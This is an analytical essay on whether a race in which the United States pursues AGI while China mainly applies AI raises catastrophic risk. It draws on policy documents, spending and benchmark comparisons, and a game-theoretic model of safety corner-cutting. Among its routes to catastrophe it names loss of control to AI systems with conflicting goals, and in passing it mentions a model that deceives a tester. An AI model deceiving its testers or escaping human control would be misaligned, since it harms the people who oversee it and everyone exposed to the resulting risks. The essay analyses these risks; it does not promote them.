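# Racing to AGI or Applying AI: What the Choice Does to Catastrophic Risk

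## What the two kinds of AI programme are and what is claimed about them

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and observers commonly describe them as wanting different things from it. Several American companies say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI and is now aiming beyond it (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). China's leader, Xi Jinping, has pressed Chinese technology firms to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to OODA Loop, a news service on technology and security. Applications here means cheap, practical tools that make the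 economy more efficient.

People draw opposite conclusions about the danger of this situation. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told an audience in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Elgan (2026) quotes this remark in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* and disagrees with it. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the contest itself could take all of humanity "off a cliff". Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but argues that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could do more harm than the threat it is meant to counter.

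The underlying question is whether competition between a side that races for AGI and a side that mostly applies AI makes a catastrophe more or less likely than it would otherwise be. The answer depends a good deal on what this competition is compared with.

### Terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Other definitions set different thresholds. Amadori and colleagues use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) combines two thresholds, describing systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires systems to match the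 most competent humans and to be able to act alone over long periods. This ability to act alone probably matters more for danger than the exact capability threshold. A system that can run a company's servers for a month poses different risks from one that answers a hard question and then waits. Superintelligence is the next step up, AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every field.

A frontier programme, run by a state or a company, aims mainly to build the most capable general AI, up to AGI and beyond. An applied programme aims mainly to spread useful AI through industry, services and government, a process economists call diffusion. It still needs good models, and often uses open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them.

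Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI when the goal of getting there before others mainly drives its decisions about advanced AI. Such an actor therefore avoids any rule or self-restraint that would slow its own work, and tries to slow its competitors down. A laboratory running a frontier programme could in principle build towards AGI without doing either. Much of the dispute is about whether it could do so when it has a rival.

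Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event, or a chain of events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. This threshold, which comes from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, excludes mass unemployment, most cyberattacks and any accident on the scale of a plane crash or a chemical leak, however serious these are. Safety effort is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer spends on making AI less dangerous, plus any delay it accepts for that purpose. Delay counts because a company that holds back a finished model for two months, while its researchers find out why the model deceived a tester, loses what the model would have earned in that time.

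### Routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals gain power and people cannot stop them. Misuse means that a person, a group or a government deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a pathogen or seizing dictatorial power. War could begin when a state attacks a rival to keep it from getting AGI first, or when AI weapons and surveillance make nuclear deterrence less stable. Gradual loss of human influence can happen without malice or malfunction, as firms and governments hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors do, until people no longer control the institutions they live under.

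Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes, adding a slower kind of collapse in which rapid AI advances disrupt one social system after another until several fail together. They stress that the routes rest on different assumptions, so doubting a machine takeover is no reason to dismiss preventive war. For the same reason, alignment, the technical work of making AI act as its makers intend, would close off only the first route, since a tyrant could still use perfectly obedient AI.

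*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause and lists "AI race" alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and rogue AI. A race kills nobody by itself, but it matters because it changes how likely the other dangers are. It could make some more likely and others less likely.

### Compared with what?

In a mixed race, one side runs a frontier programme and the other runs an applied one. At least three other arrangements could replace it.

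| Arrangement | Who attempts AGI | What the sides compete over | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed race | One side | AGI on one side, adoption and markets on the other | Haste at the frontier, loose safeguards in deployment |
| Symmetric AGI race | Every side | Getting to AGI first | Haste everywhere, and fear of coming second |
| Race in deployment only | Nobody | Customers, productivity, technical standards | Misuse, and growing dependence on AI |
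| Coordinated slowdown | Nobody for now, or each side under shared rules | Whatever the agreement leaves open | Cheating, or a breakdown of the agreement |

One can consistently believe that a mixed race is safer than a symmetric one but more dangerous than a slowdown. Many people who disagree on the subject have different rows of this table in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest. Their argument depends on a country's opponent being open to influence, and they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what.

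The rows also differ in how attainable they are. A slowdown needs rivals to agree on limits and have a way to verify that each is keeping to them, and a very safe arrangement is a poor basis for comparison if no government will enter it. Critics of a slowdown often attack a unilateral halt, which is a different proposal and does not appear in the table. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) sharply criticises race talk but grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

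The comparison also has to include risks that arise after the first AGI is built, because a later system could behave badly even if the first behaves well. An arrangement that gets one careful developer safely to AGI, but then lets the technology spread without rules, may only delay the risk. A mixed race can also become a symmetric one if the applied side decides to race too, so the total risk of a mixed race has to include the chance of that happening.

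### The two arguments

Those who think that a mixed race raises catastrophic risk reason roughly like this:

1. A frontier programme that believes it is in a race trades away safety effort for speed, even if its rival is not trying to build AGI.
2. The rival sees this, fears what a winner could do to it, and either starts a frontier programme of its own or prepares to stop the other by force.
3. The applied side meanwhile spreads capable AI to very many users with few safeguards.
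4. Thinner safety effort makes loss of control likelier, a frightened rival makes war likelier, and wide access makes misuse likelier.
5. So a mixed race is more dangerous than a coordinated slowdown or a race in deployment only.

The opposing argument goes:

1. A front-runner whose rival is not chasing AGI has a comfortable lead, and can spend some of it on being careful.
2. Every attempt at AGI is another chance for something to go wrong, and a mixed race contains fewer attempts.
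3. Wide deployment teaches companies, regulators and the public how AI fails while the failures are still small enough to repair.
4. So a mixed race is less dangerous than a symmetric AGI race.

The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Their premises conflict, especially about the front-runner, which cuts corners in one argument and has time to spare in the other. Which of these happens depends less on what the rival is doing than on what the front-runner believes the rival is doing. A government convinced that China is months from AGI will behave as if it were in a symmetric race, whatever Chinese firms are working on. In a January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarised, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Doing both is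 possible with a long lead but hard with a short one.

Proponents of the premise about provocation tend to overlook one of its limits. If the worst that provocation can do is turn a mixed race into a symmetric one, it doesn't show that the mixed race was worse than the symmetric one. The premise matters a great deal when a mixed race is compared with a slowdown, because provocation might wreck the slowdown. To show that a mixed race is also worse than a symmetric one, proponents would have to argue that a rival who joins late, behind and frightened, is more dangerous than one who raced from the start. That is possible, but it needs its own evidence.

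The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, that distributing them is a deliberate, state-backed strategy, and that the risks are growing as the models become more capable. The committee worries mainly about dependence on a rival's technology, as with the telecoms company Huawei, a harm well short of 100 million deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how the spread of AI could lead to catastrophe: when many people hold a dangerous tool, it takes only one of them to use it, and the least cautious developer decides what is available to everybody. This reasoning applies to any open-weight model, though, and the committee's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, so the applied side is not alone in spreading AI.

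An applied programme might also invest in safety voluntarily. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that deployment across a whole economy requires public trust, which makes safety a condition of success. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as a car that brakes late or a medical tool that gets doses wrong. The argument is much weaker for rare disasters, because the public can trust a product for years before the first one happens.

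These disagreements reflect different expectations about what AGI would be. Amadori and colleagues find three main views among experts. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. For them, the worst outcome is that the wrong side wins. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree that such systems would be that powerful but expect humans to lose control of them, in which case it hardly matters which country builds them. People in the "replacement" camp expect AI to take over many jobs without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. On that view, the applied programme can seem to be the one based on a correct understanding of the technology. Many experts hedge between these views, so the labels are better applied to arguments than to individual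 experts.

### How Washington came to talk of a race

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance became popular in policy circles. Anyone who accepted all three had little reason to consider any policy except keeping China from building it first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a dramatic version of this argument in an essay on the coming decade of AI, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

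On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, formally advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The name refers to the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. The Commission made 32 recommendations that year and listed this one first among the ten it considered most important. It proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign funded multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put a project's orders ahead of others. Neither step concerns the safety of the resulting system. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The following February, Axios (2025)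 interviewed two of them and described a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended much regulation of AI.

Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying the rules would hurt American prospects in the AGI race with China.

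The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" on its cover and a comparison to the space race on its first page. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it as a sign that governments are embracing an AGI race, but it fits that description only loosely. The terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. The prize is "global dominance", which the White House expects to go to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem and so sets the world's standards. The plan does call for the most powerful AI systems in the world. But it also identifies "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck, and proposes a "try-first" culture for American industry, support for open-weight models, and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. Much of this is an applied programme. The plan also pairs deregulation with some safety effort,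 including research on how to understand and control AI models, tests of frontier systems for national-security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a race in gross domestic product. The Commission's version had a finishing line, but in the Action Plan it is hard to say where the line would be or how anyone would know they had crossed it.

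The blurring has continued. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins," but did not say what winning would mean. That same month, Bauschard asked Amodei which capabilities a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported Chinese experts as replying that no winner could escape the shared risks. That argument suits China, which Washington wants to hold back, but it could still be true. On the eve of a White House meeting between Trump and Xi about AI security, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagined Xi responding to a request to slow down by saying that if the Americans were worried that their AI was spinning out of control, they should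 do something about it.

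## How far the American and Chinese programmes differ

The arguments for and against a mixed race rest on the assumption that American developers are pursuing AGI while China is applying AI. If China is also racing to AGI, the race is already symmetric.

### What Beijing has planned

China's cabinet set out the applied programme in August 2025. In its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, the State Council (2025) told every ministry and province to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. The instructions range from crop breeding and elder care to the handling of bids for public contracts. Two widely quoted targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

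These targets count the uptake of smart devices and agents, though commentators often misreport them. The State Council's definition of smart devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The target has no stated denominator, so it is unclear whether 70% refers to households, workers or devices in use. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in an official newspaper, described it as 70% adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), by the state broadcaster CGTN, mentions only the devices. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, told Axios readers that the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy, which would be far more demanding. China could get a long way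 towards the actual target simply as people replace their phones. The target shows the direction of government policy, but it is a poor guide to how deeply factories or hospitals will use AI.

The State Council also asked for work on basic theory, new model architectures and very large computing clusters, all of which an applied programme can use.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs to 2030, points the same way. Five-year plans steer budgets and tell officials what their superiors will reward. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), the 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one gives priority to productive use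 and repeats much of the AI+ document nearly word for word. The head of China's economic planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. The plan also has a good deal on safety, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the only concrete risks in it are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers were doing so well.

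### Half a sentence on general AI

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, after encouraging innovation in agents, robots and a few other technologies, China's planners promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This phrase has drawn more attention abroad than the rest of the plan. In *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the source of this translation, the consultancy Trivium China calls the phrase the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

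The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, but *tongyong* can mean either general or suitable for general use. Beijing may therefore have cautiously taken up the American laboratories' goal of AGI, or it may want models that can do many jobs instead of one, as ChatGPT already could in 2022.

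Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, prefers the translation "general-purpose". So do some participants in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, who add that even the English phrase contains nothing about beating humans at every task. But the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the same Chinese term in its name, and it says it aims to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Chinese speakers evidently use the term in both senses, so the intended meaning can't be determined from the wording alone.

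The phrase's placement is better evidence. It appears in the five-year plan, but the premier's work report for 2026, which sets the tasks for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers general AI worth researching but not urgent. Trivium China suspects that officials doubt whether ever-larger models are the only way to reach AGI, and do not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. A government that expected AGI by 2028, and expected the winner to dominate the world, would probably have written more than half a sentence about it.

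### The gap in spending

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest slightly more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The four American companies therefore average roughly $160 billion each for the year, about nine times Alibaba's $18 billion a year.

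Most of this money buys data centres, which can be used to train new models or to run existing ones for customers. The American total therefore includes a great deal of spending on deployment. The Chinese total also leaves out spending by national and local governments. The gap is good evidence that the two sides have different resources, but weaker evidence that they have different aims.

### The case that Beijing wants both

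The most thorough argument against the view that China is applying AI rather than pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, which the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, published in October 2025. It holds that the Communist Party never chose between frontier research and diffusion. On this account, diffusion brings growth, revenue and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China general models that no foreign government can take away and keeps open a path to AGI. Each funds or justifies the other, so the emphasis on applications in official documents does not show that the Party is indifferent to AGI.

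Much of the evidence comes from documents and speeches. In 2017 China's State Council listed general AI models and theory among its research goals. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American investors with its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage, and gave basic theory as much weight as deployment. Two months later the industry ministry called for general and industry-specific models to advance together.

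The rest of the evidence is institutional. The Beijing institute, BIGAI, dates from 2020 and has the backing of two national ministries, the city government and two leading universities. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund work on large models and look for new paths to AGI, including systems with bodies and systems modelled on the brain. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI, with provincial subsidies worth millions for some of the Anhui winners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in 2025.

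The logic of this argument is sound. American companies also use revenue from today's products to pay for research on tomorrow's, and nobody concludes that they have no interest in AGI. But the evidence is uneven. Many of the documents use the ambiguous *tongyong*, and the Jamestown Foundation treats them as evidence of an AGI goal even where its own translation says only "general artificial intelligence" or "General AI". The competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for *applications* of general AI, which makes more sense if the organisers meant general-purpose models. Jamestown also describes the AI+ targets as linked to AGI, although they count devices and agents, and it concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. BIGAI is stronger evidence, because its mission is hard to read as anything except AGI in roughly the American sense. However, a research institute is weak evidence of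 a national race, and the five-year plan released five months later hardly treats AGI as the "top-priority project" that Jamestown describes.

The ambitions of company leaders are easier to establish. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings treats the two men as exceptions in an industry that talks mostly about efficiency, adoption and robots. These exceptions matter because DeepSeek and Alibaba build two of the best-known families of Chinese models, and one determined laboratory is enough to make a second attempt at AGI. China also has many other strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing cast of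 dozens of them. Most may have no interest in AGI, but the race would become crowded if even a few changed their minds.

### Choice or shortage

China lacks enough advanced chips, largely because of American export controls. A country in that position would probably concentrate on efficiency and applications whatever its leaders wanted. China's emphasis on applications could therefore be a strategy, or China could be pursuing frontier AI as far as its hardware allows. In the second case, the emphasis might change if the shortage ended.

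In January 2026 senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and the model developer Zhipu warned that China's AI industry lacked the resources to catch OpenAI and Anthropic, and they blamed US chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese efforts to close the gap by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware remotely. American officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

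Demand for chips does not prove that a laboratory is pursuing AGI, since serving hundreds of millions of customers also takes chips. Better evidence would be how the laboratory divides scarce chips between experiments on future models and paying users. Another sign would be if Beijing took chips from ordinary businesses and concentrated them in one or two favoured laboratories. The clearest test is how China uses the extra chips when the shortage eases.

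When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to protect the market for Chinese chips, according to Brookings. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would have bought every H200 on offer, so the decision shows that speed was not Beijing's overriding aim. Beijing may still want AGI and be preparing for a long contest that it would lose if it depended on Nvidia.

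The five-year plan mostly fits this reading. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, notes that it supports leasing computing power and cutting its cost for small and medium-sized firms, which gives more firms access to hardware. Kendra Schaefer, of Trivium China, describes plans for a national network that would send work to underused data centres. The planners also want to explore building very large clusters, so computing power could still become concentrated. For now, the emphasis on applying AI looks like a choice by the state and, for at least some of the leading companies, a constraint.

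### The American half

The description of the United States is also too simple. *Two Loops* (2026), by USCC, the commission that urged Congress in 2024 to fund a race to AGI, rightly finds that the leading American laboratories have concentrated their investment on frontier models that need enormous computing power. But the same companies also run some of the most widely used software in the world. OpenAI says in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people use its products each week, which makes it one of the largest deployers of AI anywhere, whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence.

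The adoption measures in the White House's Action Plan suggest that Washington's policy is mixed too. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between that document and China's five-year plan. Both governments want AI to develop and spread faster, and both favour open models despite the safety risks. He sees the biggest difference in the role of the state, with Washington removing obstacles while Beijing builds an industry.

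It is not even clear that China is ahead in adoption. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares three surveys and finds a different answer in each. The table adds narrower measures from CSIS and the DigiChina forum.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
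| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Use of cloud computing | about 28% | about 60% |
| Cities with commercial robotaxis | more than 20 | six |

The surveys disagree partly because they count different things. A firm where three people use a chatbot counts as an adopter in a survey of organisations, but adds only three people to Microsoft's total. Even in the SAS survey, American firms were slightly ahead in *fully* implementing generative AI. Microsoft's percentages are higher for the United States, but China's population is so much larger that they imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Some American firms also use Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Alibaba's Qwen for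 customer service. China is clearly ahead in robots and driverless taxis, but which country appears ahead in office work and everyday use probably depends on the survey.

### How far behind China is at the frontier

Estimates of China's lag in months rest on a simple idea: find the American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, and see how much earlier it came out. The difficulty is in deciding what "about as well" means across dozens of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, explains its method in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It borrows a technique that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Every model gets a capability score, θ, and every task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

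p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI's statisticians choose the scores that best fit the actual results of 35 models on 15 sets of tests. On the scale they publish, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would become one that solves it about 91% of the time.

By this method GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released in June 2026, roughly equals OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it matches an Anthropic model from February, a lag of four months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found a lag of about eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own capabilities index, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Many of the best open models are Chinese,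 and Britain's AI Security Institute places open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Other estimates are percentages and sound more dramatic. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and that the index's editors declared the gap "effectively closed". The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% by October.

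Models with nearly equal scores on one test can differ widely on a harder one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so both were close to the maximum. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Private tests are also harder to prepare for, and Z.ai rated its model's coding ability higher than CAISI did. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the competitors, but it publishes its method, and Epoch AI's average is close to its results.

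The estimates in months also have weaknesses. A single capability score combines strengths and weaknesses that might matter separately. V4 Pro, for example, nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but fell well short in abstract reasoning. Companies can also release models faster than evaluators can test them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed that it was comparable to the best American systems. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In a preliminary joint test, British and American government researchers found that K3 trailed well behind in cyber skills, but CAISI cautions that this result rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. All these comparisons leave out any models that companies have built but not released.

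Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, give or take a few months. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI thought in the spring that it was widening, but the percentage gaps shrank during the summer and autumn. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag.

Half a year is a surprisingly small gap for companies with a fraction of their American rivals' money, but it doesn't prove that China is racing for the frontier, because following costs less than leading. A fast follower, a competitor that reproduces the leader's advances soon afterwards, can learn from published research and train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Brookings attributes part of the Chinese performance to distillation and much of the rest to real engineering advances.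 Staying six months behind would suit an applied programme very well, but it would also suit a frontier programme that was waiting for better chips.

### A different complaint about AGI

Much of the best-known writing on this contrast is about which country will prosper. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argued that American technology firms were letting AGI distract them while China got on with useful applications. CSIS groups their argument with similar ones, including a suggestion by Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States may be pursuing the wrong goal. CSIS also warns that a collapse of confidence in AGI could do a lot of damage, because the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding investment in data centres and related equipment and software.

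All of this could be true without making a catastrophe any likelier. If the United States lost markets to cheaper Chinese tools, or its stock market crashed, it would be poorer, but nobody would have lost control of an AI system. Pursuing AGI first could also succeed commercially and still end in disaster. Schmidt and Xu's complaint bears on catastrophic risk only through its remedy. If American firms moved money and talent from the frontier to applications, there would be fewer or slower attempts at AGI. If they added applications without moving those resources, frontier work would continue as before.

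### How much of the premise stands

The contrast holds best for governments' plans and for investment. Beijing's main policy is to spread AI through the economy, and it has passed up chances to move faster at the frontier. The American companies that lead the field are trying to build AGI and spending several times as much as their Chinese rivals.

Both countries pursue AGI and apply AI, but in different proportions. The United States has a frontier programme and an enormous deployment of AI, often inside the same company. China has a state-run applied programme, which includes a few laboratories and institutes that want AGI and trail the leaders by about half a year. Liang and Wu are evidence against the view that the AGI race is a fiction because only the United States is taking part. The view that both countries are racing in the same way is hard to reconcile with Beijing's decision to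 turn down chips.

A mixed race is therefore a reasonable approximation for late 2026, but it is probably not stable. Better Chinese chips could change it, as could a decision in Beijing that general AI had become urgent. In either case, China could build on laboratories that already exist.

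## How a race can reduce the effort spent on safety

A front-runner may neglect safety to stay ahead of a rival, or its lead may give it time for safety work. Nobody can rerun the race to AGI and compare the results, so economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied the question with small mathematical models. Many of these extend one short paper, whose main result takes a few lines of algebra.

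### The original model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner then avoids disaster with probability s, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everybody.

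A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader picks a safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Alternatively, the follower can make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of almost s − d. So cutting pays whenever

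s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore sets s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1. If it took more care, the follower would overtake it. It has no reason to take less, since it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top two teams in a field of any size. They suggest that real teams might reach this level gradually, with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the other.

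| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | about 0.83 | about 17% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | anything above 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, a leader that chose a careful s = 0.8 would lose. The follower could win with s just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.32 it would get by accepting defeat. If the leader chose s = 0.5 instead, the follower would get 0.2 whether it won or accepted defeat, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety. The most alarming result is in the bottom row, where two exactly matched teams with any enmity at all abandon every precaution.

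### What the formula implies for a mixed race

Under this formula, a mixed race is safer if the applied side is far behind and unlikely to make a desperate attempt to overtake. A country that uses most of its chips and engineers to apply AI in factories and hospitals will probably fall further behind at the frontier, which raises d. A government that expects to prosper by using AI, whoever invents it, has a low e. Once d is at least as large as e, the front-runner can take every precaution and still win.

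In the two-team case, it is the follower's enmity that matters, because the follower decides whether to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues' model obscures this by giving every team the same enmity. In the race between the United States and China, the White House's talk of "global dominance" gives the Chinese government a reason to dread an American victory, and the more it dreads one, the less room American developers have to be careful. A leader that overestimates how close or desperate its rival is will also drop precautions it could have kept.

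Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a government values its own victory at 10, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a disaster at −10. The rival's safe victory is 10 points worse than its own victory and a disaster is 20 points worse, so e is 10/20, or 0.5. If the government comes to believe that a disaster would be far worse, say −90, e falls to 10/100, or 0.1, although it likes its rival no better. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the severity of a catastrophe as a separate quantity, and find that when it is high enough, a front-runner may pause even while the laggard races.

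Today's lead, d, is hard to express in the model's units. A lead of 1 equals the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would take 12 months, the American lead of about six months gives a d of 0.5. If they would take four months, d is 1.5, and the leader can be completely careful no matter how hostile its rival is. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take for AGI, so we can't tell from the lead in months whether it is big enough for the leader to be completely careful.

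### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

To study races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with µ = 4 and maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
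| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three rows. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, and each team has a smaller chance of winning if it stays careful. But when teams know only their own strength and skill matters enough, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

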